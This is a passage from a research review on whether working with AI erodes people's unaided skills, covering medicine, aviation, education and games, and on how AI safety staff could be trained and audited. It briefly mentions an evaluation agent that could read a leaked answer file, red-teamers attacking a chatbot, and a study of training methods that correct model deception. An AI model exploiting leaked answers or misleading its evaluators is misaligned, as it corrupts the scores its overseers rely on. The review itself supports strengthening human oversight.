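The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant change after the AI was removed, with three doing better and three doing worse. By a rough conversion of the margin of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it much, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

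Pedersen and colleagues suggest both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps doctors search less carefully during periods when they use AI and return to normal after they stop. The Japanese result fits this explanation less well, because those doctors were also still using AI in other examinations.

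Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and medical reasoning, calls the Polish finding a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or a design open to other explanations. Together, the three studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is unlikely, but a smaller or temporary loss is quite possible. None of them lasted long enough to show how a decade of use would affect skill.

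### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots are a better guide to the effects of long use. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it along a programmed route.

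The study separates hand-eye skill (reading the instruments and moving the controls) from cognitive skill, which includes keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and noticing that an instrument has failed. All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in flying by hand and in navigating by radio beacons. Only two still sometimes practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and none still practised navigating without the computer.

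The pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well. While arriving at an airport, they strayed from an assigned speed 7 times in 48 without either aid, compared with 4 in 48 on autopilot. They missed an assigned altitude 5 times without the aids and once on autopilot. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with 16 pilots the study could have missed a modest decline. Casner and colleagues thought the skills had weakened enough to perhaps merit more practice.

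The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the cognitive tasks. When they navigated without the computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew a programmed route by hand during an arrival, their altitude errors averaged 732 feet. Errors of thousands of feet presumably come from losing track of the plan rather than from handling the controls clumsily.

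Pilots could also do worse with some of their aids than with none. When flying by hand after abandoning a landing, they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with the flight director and automatic throttle, but on only 2 of 32 with neither. In discussing similar errors during arrivals, the study suggests that pilots may not have fully understood the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot. Safety staff who lose their best assistant and fall back on a weaker one could have similar trouble, because knowing how to work with the old assistant and how to work alone may not prepare them to work with the weaker one.

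Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they began using automation, so they infer the loss from the pilots' earlier training. In a 1971 experiment that supports this inference, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues conclude that cognitive skills need regular practice, no matter how well people first learned them.

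This is a warning for safety staff, because little of their work is manual. Someone debugging an evaluation has to remember the steps, keep track of what they have ruled out, picture what the software is doing and notice when a result looks wrong. Those are close to the skills the pilots had trouble with. The comparison is weaker for judgements such as whether an experiment supports a claim about a model's honesty, because the pilots' tasks had set procedures and correct answers.

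Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a similar case from a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. The accountants in the study had used an automated system, not based on AI, for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This was only one group, but they were experienced professionals who actually lost their tool, and the tasks were part of their ordinary work.

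Pilots may keep more of their skill if they pay attention to what the automation is doing. During the simulator flights, an experimenter asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, but only 7% of the time when they flew without autopilot or the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation also tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. This is only a correlation in 16 people, and less able pilots may have been more inclined to daydream. But if attention preserves skill, a researcher who follows an AI agent's reasoning should lose less of it than one who waits for the answer.

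### Aviation's rules on practice

According to Casner and colleagues, American rules let pilots go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, provided they carry no passengers. The limit is six months for flying by instruments, which is more demanding cognitively. These limits don't apply to a pilot who flies every week but leaves the navigation to the computer. For the same reason, years on a safety team would be a poor measure of competence.

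Airlines also have procedures for checking the automation. When the flight management computer calculates a new point to begin the descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation of their own. When the computer changes the course, they should check the new course against a chart. These checks give pilots a little navigation practice on every flight, as well as a chance to catch a mistake. A safety researcher could similarly estimate a result before reading the AI's analysis.

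The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has encouraged more flying by hand for over a decade. It issued alerts to airlines about this in 2013 and 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines fuller guidance on flying by hand, managing automated systems and monitoring the flight. An extract that a pilot posted on an internet forum (bLizZuE, in *AC 120-123*) encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time. It also recommends practising with different combinations of the automatic systems, which would address the trouble that Casner and colleagues' pilots had with partial automation. The document is guidance, so airlines do not have to follow it.

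### Getting skill back, and checking the AI

The Norwegian study is also weak evidence about how quickly experts recover. The experienced doctors' examinations after the AI was removed took place, on average, about four months later than those with it. If their unaided performance had dipped while they were using AI, it had largely recovered by then. But Pedersen and colleagues did not measure unaided performance during the AI phase, so there may have been no dip. The accountants and pilots might need longer to recover, because they had gone years without doing some of the tasks. They may have to relearn procedures they have forgotten, which is harder than starting to pay close attention again.

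Less experienced people had less skill to lose, and in Norway they gained more from the AI. Their detection rate rose by nearly 8 percentage points while they had it, but most of that increase seems to have disappeared once they no longer did, as in Trattner's "verification on loan". Their rate afterwards was still higher than their initial rate, but the difference nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. This result is uncertain because the analysis does not adjust for differences between patients, and three of the seven doctors did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase.

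Experts should be better than learners at checking an AI, because they can form an opinion without it, but the medical evidence is mixed. Sánchez describes an experiment in which people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another study, a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained to use AI. Doctors can also fail to benefit when the AI is right. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The doctors evidently did not get, or did not accept, much of the help GPT-4 could have given. So experienced evaluators' knowledge may help little if they use it only after reading the AI's answer, or if they dismiss a correct answer because it conflicts with what they know.

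Experts do have one clear advantage in noticing lost skill, because they have done the work unaided and can remember roughly how well it went. Some of Anthropic's engineers thought their own skills were fading, though nobody tested whether they were right. But memory is an unreliable guide for experts who rarely work unaided, and the pilots who no longer practised navigation would have had few chances to find out how much skill they had lost.

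## When does practice with AI leave people better on their own?

Practice with AI can make people better at working alone, though in most of the experiments described so far it left them worse than people who had practised unaided. The outcome seems to depend largely on what the AI reveals and when. The evidence again comes from outside AI safety, from students, game players, paid volunteers and customer-support agents.

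### One model, two sets of instructions

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4, or with only their notes and textbook.

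The first chatbot, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave students the solution if they asked. The second, GPT Tutor, had instructions to ask for the student's own work, start with small hints and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes. In one problem, students had to find a line parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student had made no progress, GPT Tutor was told to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3, it was told to warn them that they had misread the equation.

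The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the scores behind the headline results. The scores below are out of 100, and each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

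GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made almost no difference to exam scores.

The two chatbots differed in accuracy and in how much of the solution they revealed. GPT Base was right only about half the time when asked for the answer, so it might have harmed learning by teaching students mistakes. But on practice problems that it tended to get wrong because of faulty reasoning, its users did no worse than expected on the matching exam problems. Its users also most often just asked for the answer. Bastani and colleagues conclude that copying was the main problem, which seems right, although they did not test a chatbot that was always correct and still revealed solutions.

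GPT Tutor removed the harm but did not produce a gain in the exam. Students who used it got more than twice as many marks in practice as the control group, who worked from a textbook, but the two groups did about equally well in the exam. The GPT Tutor students probably did learn something, since they matched a group that was also practising. They thought GPT Tutor had improved their exam results, but the scores show no such gain. The estimate leaves room for a modest effect, from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%.

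### A button that reveals the answer

*AI-Enabled Chess Training* (Poulidis) reports a clearer test of letting people ask for answers, a 12-week randomised trial with more than 200 chess-club members. At critical moments, a training app alerted players that there was a best move to find, but did not show it. After they moved, the app confirmed that they had found the best move or revealed and explained the one they had missed. One group received only these alerts and feedback, while the other also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

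Players without the help button improved by 64%, and those with it by 30%. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that the harm came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within the player's ability. Help with trivial or far too difficult problems made little difference. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, so less practice probably explains under half of the difference between the groups.

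The players knew they were relying on the button too much, yet their requests for tips rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. More motivated players lost less, but stronger players were no better protected than beginners. This is a reason not to assume that senior safety staff will use an assistant in ways that preserve their skills. In a survey afterwards, 40% of the players with the button said they would choose training without tips (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*).

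The trial shows which of the two designs was better, but it can't show whether either was better than ordinary practice because it had no randomly assigned group that trained without AI. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than students outside the study, but those students may have been less keen to improve.

### Explaining why the learner's answer is wrong

The feedback in the chess app responded to a move the player had already made. An AI can also try to predict a learner's mistake and explain it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in a randomised experiment with 628 American adults. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without an AI, then five more alone.

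An ordinary explanation lists reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation gives reasons for preferring that choice to another. For someone who wants to lose weight, a contrastive explanation might be that running is better than pilates because running is a cardio exercise and pilates isn't. A separate model, trained on other people's answers, predicted which wrong choice a person was likely to make.

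| Help during practice | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted wrong answer | 47% |

Contrasting the AI's choice with a predicted mistake was clearly better than giving an ordinary explanation. Surprisingly, making people answer first and then contrasting the AI's choice with theirs was not clearly better, although the results for the two kinds of contrast were too close to tell apart. So this experiment supports explaining a likely mistake, but only weakly supports making learners answer first.

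The comparison with no AI is less trustworthy. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people only from the groups with AI, if they scored below 20% during practice or kept choosing the same exercise. These uneven exclusions could have produced some of the gap, as in the first of the fraction experiments, and adjusting for scores on the first five questions would correct only part of that. The gains were also small in absolute terms, since the difference between 32% and 47% is less than one question out of five. The test also came straight after practice.

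### Good examples

A few experiments found that people improved more by practising with AI than by practising alone. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those who used the tool put in less effort but improved more on a writing test the next day. In a second experiment, people who had used the tool again did better than those who had practised alone, but no better than those who had only seen an AI-written letter that they couldn't edit. The benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing a good example.

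Examples may help less when the skill is finding faults. A cover letter shows most of what makes it good, but a corrected scoring script doesn't show how anyone found the error. A useful example for an evaluator would need to include the wrong guesses and the evidence that ruled them out.

Worked solutions show more of the process. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, mathematics learners gained 17% with solutions written by ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. Gains with ChatGPT's solutions were not statistically significantly different from gains with help written by human tutors, but this doesn't show that the two are equivalent, as the title claims. The comparison with no help also doesn't show whether learners would have gained as much from a textbook.

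### Customer-support agents during outages

There are fewer chances at work to see what people have learned, because nobody normally takes the tool away. Outages provided one at a firm where customer-support agents had an AI that suggested replies during chats. When the AI failed, agents who had used it for three months were faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for about a month were not much faster.

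This improvement appeared among agents who had followed many of the AI's suggestions, but not among those who often ignored them. Relying on the AI's answers harmed learning in the chess trial, but a support agent who tries a suggested reply gets feedback from the customer's reaction. The agents could also reuse good phrases in later chats, while a chess player rarely meets the same position twice. Debugging evaluations is probably more like chess in this respect, because the faults vary and a wrong fix can still produce a believable score.

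The outage evidence is observational. The outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and they were not necessarily random, so agents may have had different kinds of chats during them. The estimates also measure chat length, not whether agents solved the customers' problems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, found that AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce how often customers had to come back. It leaves long-run learning and deskilling to future research, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have kept any of their gains without the AI.

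In some tasks, practicing with AI seems to make little difference to how well people do later without it. Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, had 189 adults play a 16-minute game in which they intercepted moving objects for points. An AI planned up to three interceptions ahead but showed the player only where to click next. Players who always had the AI scored about 10% higher than those who never did. Players who had it for only the first half did about as well in the second half as those who had never had it.

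Karny and colleagues think people had little reason to rely on the AI for their thinking because the game depended on quick perception, and they expect more dependence in strategic tasks. Diagnosing an evaluation is much more like a strategic task. Participants also practiced with the AI for only eight minutes before losing access to it.

### What Go and chess players learned

Professional Go players have a strong reason to learn from AI and have had years to do so. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose substantially after the program AlphaGo defeated a former world champion in 2016 and other strong programs appeared.

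Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved only by memorising the AI's moves by looking for improvement where memorising would not help. They found it among moves that differed from the program's choice and among moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line. It also appeared after move 20, by which point almost every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. This is good evidence that players learned something they could apply to new positions, which is a kind of transfer.

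This evidence compares two periods, not players who did and didn't study with AI, so other changes in how professionals trained could have contributed. But the programs probably played a large part, because the rise was so sharp and came after decades of little change.

The evidence from ordinary chess players is less encouraging. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,000 people on a website where players can ask an AI to analyse a game after they finish it, so the help cannot replace their own attempt. People who used it appeared to improve more, but the gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for their motivation. Better players used the feedback more often and got more out of it. This study is also observational, and it depends on a statistical method for separating motivation from the effect of the feedback, but it suggests that attempting a problem first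 is not enough if people then barely look at the feedback.

Riedl and Bogert also found that AI feedback made players' strategies more alike. They used 42 updates to the website as natural experiments, which makes this evidence stronger than a simple correlation. The Go players, by contrast, began to make novel moves earlier in their games. Reviewers who all train with one assistant could develop the same blind spots, so an organisation that trains them this way would want to know which effect to expect.

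### Which conditions matter

The best-supported condition is that the AI does not give away the answer while the learner could still work it out. In the chess trial, random assignment isolated the effect of a button that gave away the answer. The Turkish trial supports this condition too, but less clearly, because GPT Tutor also had better information than GPT Base.

It is less clear that learners must commit to an answer before they get help. Young (2026), in *We Need Guidelines for Learning and AI*, advises people not to use AI on their first or last attempt, which is sensible but isn't evidence. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea directly, but the results were inconclusive. Trattner proposes another test, which would compare an AI that gives its verdict immediately with one that shows evidence and asks for the user's judgement first. Trattner warns that even if the second worked better,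 the experiment wouldn't show whether the reason was extra effort, closer attention to the evidence or less influence from the AI's answer.

Explanations probably help, but their content matters. The evidence on content comes from the experiment on contrastive explanations, which randomised it. The evidence that people do better if they ask for explanations, or explain their own thinking to the AI, comes only from observing what programmers and Othello players chose to do. Observational evidence also suggests that light use does little harm. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy users of AI on logic problems improved less than comparable peers, while light users did about as well as similar people who used none. The study matched participants rather than randomly assigning how much they used AI.

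Several of the successful cases gave learners feedback on their own answers, but the chess trial did not test the effect of feedback because both groups received it. Withdrawing help gradually is a reasonable guess about how to prepare someone to work alone, but it has even less support, because none of these studies compared it with a sudden stop. GPT Tutor gave more help when a student was stuck, but the students lost all of it at once before the exam, as did people in the other experiments.

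### Practising on a misleading evaluation score

Suppose a new evaluator needs to learn to find out why an evaluation gives a misleading score. The evaluator could work through four evaluations whose faults a supervisor already understands, with less help on each one. This plan is an invented example, and nobody has tested it on safety staff.

| Case | Fault | AI help before the learner gives a diagnosis |
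|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scorer counts some failures as successes | Hints, once the learner shows their work |
| 2 | The scorer rejects "1,000" because it expects "1000" | An alert marking a group of suspicious transcripts |
| 3 | The agent can open a file containing the answers | None |
| 4, two weeks later | A fault of a different kind | None |

In the first case, a coding agent has made 100 attempts, and the evaluation counts 62 as successes. The scorer searches the output of each test run for the word "passed", so it counts "0 passed, 5 failed" as a success. Seventeen of the 62 are failures miscounted this way, which makes the true score 45.

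Before the session, the supervisor writes down the cause, the wrong diagnoses a learner is likely to make, and the evidence against each. Teachers did the same for GPT Tutor. The supervisor then tells the assistant to ask for the learner's work and not to reveal the cause.

The learner starts alone, with the transcripts, the code and ordinary documentation. After about half an hour, they write down a diagnosis, the evidence for it and an observation that would prove it wrong. Suppose they notice that some successful attempts lasted less than a minute, and conclude that the agent had found leaked answers. If they are right, the code from those attempts should work.

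If the learner gets stuck, the assistant gives one hint at a time. It might first ask what they have ruled out, then suggest comparing a very short successful attempt with a long one, and finally suggest reading the end of the test output. The learner can still use AI freely for chores such as sorting the attempts by length, since that isn't the skill they are practising. But they should choose for themselves which transcripts to read, because that choice is part of the diagnosis.

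Once the learner has committed to a diagnosis, the assistant explains why the real cause fits better than the one they chose. For example, leaked answers and a faulty scorer could both produce suspiciously quick successes, so a learner might blame a leak when the scorer is at fault. But an agent with the right answers would pass the tests, and in these attempts the agent gave up early and every test failed. This explanation addresses the learner's mistake, whereas a general account of the scoring bug might leave them believing that quick successes indicate a leak.

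**The learner then checks the explanation** by correcting the scorer and running it again on the saved output. The score should fall from 62 to 45. Like the customers' reactions for the support agents, this feedback doesn't depend on the assistant being right. The learner should also read a few of the 17 attempts, because a score that moves in the expected direction can still be wrong.

In the second case, the score is too low instead of too high, so the learner can't just repeat the previous diagnosis. The assistant now marks some transcripts as worth reading but doesn't say why, like the alerts in the chess app. In the third case, it says nothing until the learner has given a diagnosis. In the fourth, the learner works without AI throughout, and the supervisor discusses the answer with them afterwards.

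Given how the chess players used their button, the supervisor, not the learner, should decide when the assistant can reveal an answer. This rule is easier to enforce in practice sessions than in live work, where a deadline gives people a good reason to ask for the answer. Old evaluations are useful for practice because somebody has already found the fault, but someone who understands what went wrong still has to spend time preparing them.

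## How could safety practitioners be tested without AI?

A training plan for safety practitioners needs a test at the end, and the existing experiments supply only part of one. The quiz on the Trio library covered debugging and code reading, which evaluators do regularly. The endoscopists watched live video for small growths, which is a little like searching a transcript for signs of trouble. But none of the experiments tested whether people can judge a safety argument, foresee a new kind of failure, or choose the experiment most worth running.

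The results may not carry over to those skills. Unlike a programmer whose code crashes, someone who accepts a weak safety argument may never find out that they misunderstood something, so they could lose the skill without noticing. Alternatively, AI may do less damage here if people never learned much from practice that gave them so little feedback.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing safety work directly. In the study, 71 auditors tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, both with and without AI help. The AI suggested attacks, flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies and drafted the auditor's report. On average, 4.0% of attacks succeeded without this help and 14.2% with it.

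That gap of about 10 percentage points resembles the drop in performance when a tool is taken away, and much of it may have come from the AI's own ideas for attacks. It doesn't measure how well auditors who had practised with the AI would later do alone. The AI's suggestions introduced auditors to new strategies but sometimes narrowed what they tried next, so practising with it could make their later solo work better or worse.

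The auditors also often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. A test of red-teamers should therefore score how well they judge replies separately from how well they attack, because someone might still invent good attacks after they had stopped thinking hard about which replies were harmful.

### Experts with limited AI help

Two other studies recruited experienced researchers and restricted their use of AI, but only to get human scores to compare with those of AI systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents that invent training methods to correct faults such as deception. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods, spending up to eight hours on each. They could use AI to search for papers and write up the proposal,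 but they had to come up with the concept themselves.

The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults that people worked on. This is weak evidence about the researchers' ability, because they could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 that had been scored. The scoring was also harsh, since a method had to improve every one of several benchmarks to score above zero. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison either.

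*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 24 experts on eight AI research tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. They had to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude without AI help, but an AI agent wrote and ran all the code and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5, working under the same conditions, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

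Neither study compares the same skill with and without AI. That would require the same researchers, or similar ones, to do the tasks with AI helping them think of methods or interpret results. The comparison would still show only how much worse researchers perform when AI is taken away, because it wouldn't vary how they had practised.

TasteVal is still a useful model for a test because it separates judgement from coding. An evaluator who has forgotten a library's syntax but still knows which experiment to run would do well in it, despite doing badly in an ordinary coding test. A test could also look for whether people measure how much results vary between runs. In the transcripts, the strongest experts did this in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. The model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, so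 a junior researcher who learned by watching it might not learn to do so either.

### Marking judgement

Good judgement is hard to mark because experts disagree about what it is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI. At first, the researchers' preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% among the preferences they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

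Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed, and they estimate agreement on those pairs at 77%. If an organisation used the pairs as a test, someone guessing would average 50% and a typical experienced researcher about 77%. One person's score would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the test could probably distinguish an expert from someone guessing, but not a good expert from a slightly rusty one. A single manager's opinion of a proposal would be a much less reliable answer key.

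A better test would use experiments that have been run but not published. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models the description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same project, then asked them to predict its score. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores, so that a miss counted for more in projects where scores changed little. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much of the error was unavoidable chance. Safety practitioners could take the same test. Those who predict well can avoid wasting computing power on experiments whose outcome they already know, though predicting results is a different skill from choosing experiments.

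A similar method might test whether practitioners can foresee new failures. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict the failures of one generation of models from what people knew about the previous generation. An organisation could give its staff the same exercise, using incidents it had not made public, and count how many of the real failures they listed. It would need to penalise long lists, since anyone can list many things that might go wrong.

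### A minimum level of understanding

A good test needs a pass mark. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who oversee AI need a minimum level of understanding, below which they may still approve its work but can't really supervise it. The level depends on the job and covers three abilities: finding faults in plausible output, reconstructing the reasoning behind it when something goes wrong, and recognising when to stop and call for help. Strength in one can't make up for weakness in another.

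Lin and colleagues want organisations to check periodically, without AI, whether staff meet a minimum level of expertise. They suggest asking software engineers to diagnose a planted bug, explain a change before coding it, and trace the causes of a past incident. An engineer below the minimum would respond to a bug by handing it straight back to the AI. The checks don't cover memory for syntax or the ability to do the whole job by hand. If staff fall short, the organisation should give them practice, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it.

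Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the minimum. This is a conceptual model, and they give no data showing that such a point exists or where it lies. Oversight might equally decline gradually, in which case any pass mark would be a compromise between safety and cost.

A pass mark can still be grounded in the job. Take a reviewer who has time to read 100 transcripts and must be able to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. By the same calculation that gave 75 transcripts for a reader who notices 80% of flaws, this reviewer has to notice at least 59% of them:

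(1 − 0.05 × 0.59)^100 ≈ 0.05

An organisation could test safety practitioners by planting flaws in safety arguments and asking them to find the flaws without AI. Deciding how well practitioners must judge such arguments is much harder, because nobody knows how often the arguments are wrong.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining practitioners on their own recent work. Expert auditors choose a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a company trains its models. They choose some at random and others because they seem risky, for instance because they have had little human review. The auditors read the code, results and records without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting with too little notice for anyone to fill gaps in their understanding.

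The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The contributors may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions, and say if they learned something only after finishing the work. They also need a good grasp of the results, though a less thorough one than of the design, code and decisions. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers across the field have trouble with that.

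The auditors grade the team, not each person. For each important aspect of the work, at least one contributor must be able to answer questions. The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a gap, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has shown that it understands it. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold, so teams have no incentive to put it off.

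An invented case, generated by Claude Fable and edited by Bodkin and colleagues, shows why follow-up questions matter. A team of five has built a program that tries many ways of training a model, scores the results and automatically sends the best model to a queue that other teams use. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team lead describes the design fluently and explains why the program combines several measures into one score.

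An auditor then asks what happens to a training run that stops early. The lead answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing measurements with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could outrank completed ones. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every change to the code.

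In a companion case, an engineer notices that a benchmark score jumped by six points, runs the test again and reports only the second, normal result. The engineer can't say what caused the jump or justify leaving out the first run. The team still passes, with recommendations, because the engineer understands what was done and can discuss the mistake. Bodkin and colleagues want to separate ignorance from poor scientific judgement, partly so that people have no reason to hide errors. This seems sensible for an audit that can stop a release. But a team could pass every audit while reasoning badly about evidence, so an organisation that cares about judgement needs to test it in some other way.

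An audit also can't show how AI has affected someone's general ability. A researcher who learned all about a project by questioning an AI should pass, and one who could have built it without AI but didn't read the code should fail.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose that a proportion p of all contributions would fail an audit. The chance that one contribution chosen at random passes is 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

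1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give

1 − 0.75^17 = 1 − 0.0075, or about 99%

Sixteen audits would fall just short of 99%. Bodkin and colleagues describe 17 as a modest number for three months. But 17 audits are much less likely to expose a rarer problem.

| Share of work that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
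| 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |

If auditors recognised only 70% of the teams that didn't understand their work, a true rate of 25% would look like 17.5%, and they would need 24 audits to have a 99% chance of identifying at least one such team. This calculation also assumes that the audit results are independent, which is doubtful because several contributions may come from the same overworked team.

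Finding one failure also doesn't show how common failures are. At 95% confidence, one failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 29%, and a quarter with no failures would rule out rates above roughly 16%. A company could not tell from 17 audits whether understanding had declined since the previous quarter unless the decline was very large.

### Objections to the audits

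The obvious way to cheat is to have an AI explain the code shortly before the audit. To guard against this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and records from when the team approved the work. These should catch rehearsed answers but may not catch a quick learner. That engineer would at least have shown that they could recover the understanding when it mattered, but the company would still have approved work that nobody understood at the time.

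Audits might also lead companies to blame engineers for a pace of work that management set. Bodkin and colleagues reply that responsibility is collective, that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review, and that an executive has to fix it. I expect this to work less well than it sounds in a company about to launch a model, because even if performance reviews are unaffected, everyone will know whose answer stopped the launch.

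No company has yet tried the audits, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade. To test this, the proposed pilot would have two outside auditors carry out 22 audits over three months and grade separately before comparing notes, with a target of at least 90% agreement. Excluding the auditors' initial training, the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of their time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours from the company's staff. Bodkin and colleagues accept that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, they could not tell whether the staff had none or the audits had missed them.

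### Licences and hiring tests

Other industries already test people before trusting them with dangerous systems. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators need a licence, which requires a written examination and an operating test. Bodkin and colleagues cite the standards for these examinations and for certifying pilots as precedents. But they point out that such schemes certify people's understanding of engineered systems with well-understood principles, and nobody understands advanced AI that well.

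Unlike a comprehension audit, which tests a team on something it has just made, a licensing exam tests a person against a syllabus. It would therefore suit skills that every evaluator needs, such as recognising a leaked answer or working out how many transcripts to read. The syllabus would need constant revision, because an exam written for chatbots would leave out most of what can go wrong with agents. Licensing would also help little with work so new that only the people doing it could set the questions.

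Some employers bar AI from their hiring tests, but these tests only measure what a candidate can do unaided on one day, not after two years of working with agents. An employer that kept the scores and gave staff a comparable test every year would have a baseline, which most studies of deskilling lack. Candidates often practise hard for interviews, so a small drop in the first year would mean little. A drop that continued in the second and third years would be more worrying, but without a comparison group it would not prove that AI was the cause.

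### A randomised study

A proper experiment could build on the invented example of planted flaws by adding a test beforehand, to show whether anyone got worse. Staff would plant flaws in evaluation code and in short safety arguments. Flaws in an argument might include relying on an evaluation of an older model, or assuming without evidence that a monitor captures everything the model does. Participants would also predict the results of a few unpublished experiments.

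| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First test | No AI | No AI |
| Six hours of practice | Usual AI assistant | No AI |
| Delayed test, two weeks later | No AI | No AI |
| Following day | Independent AI for a random half of the cases | Independent AI for a random half of the cases |

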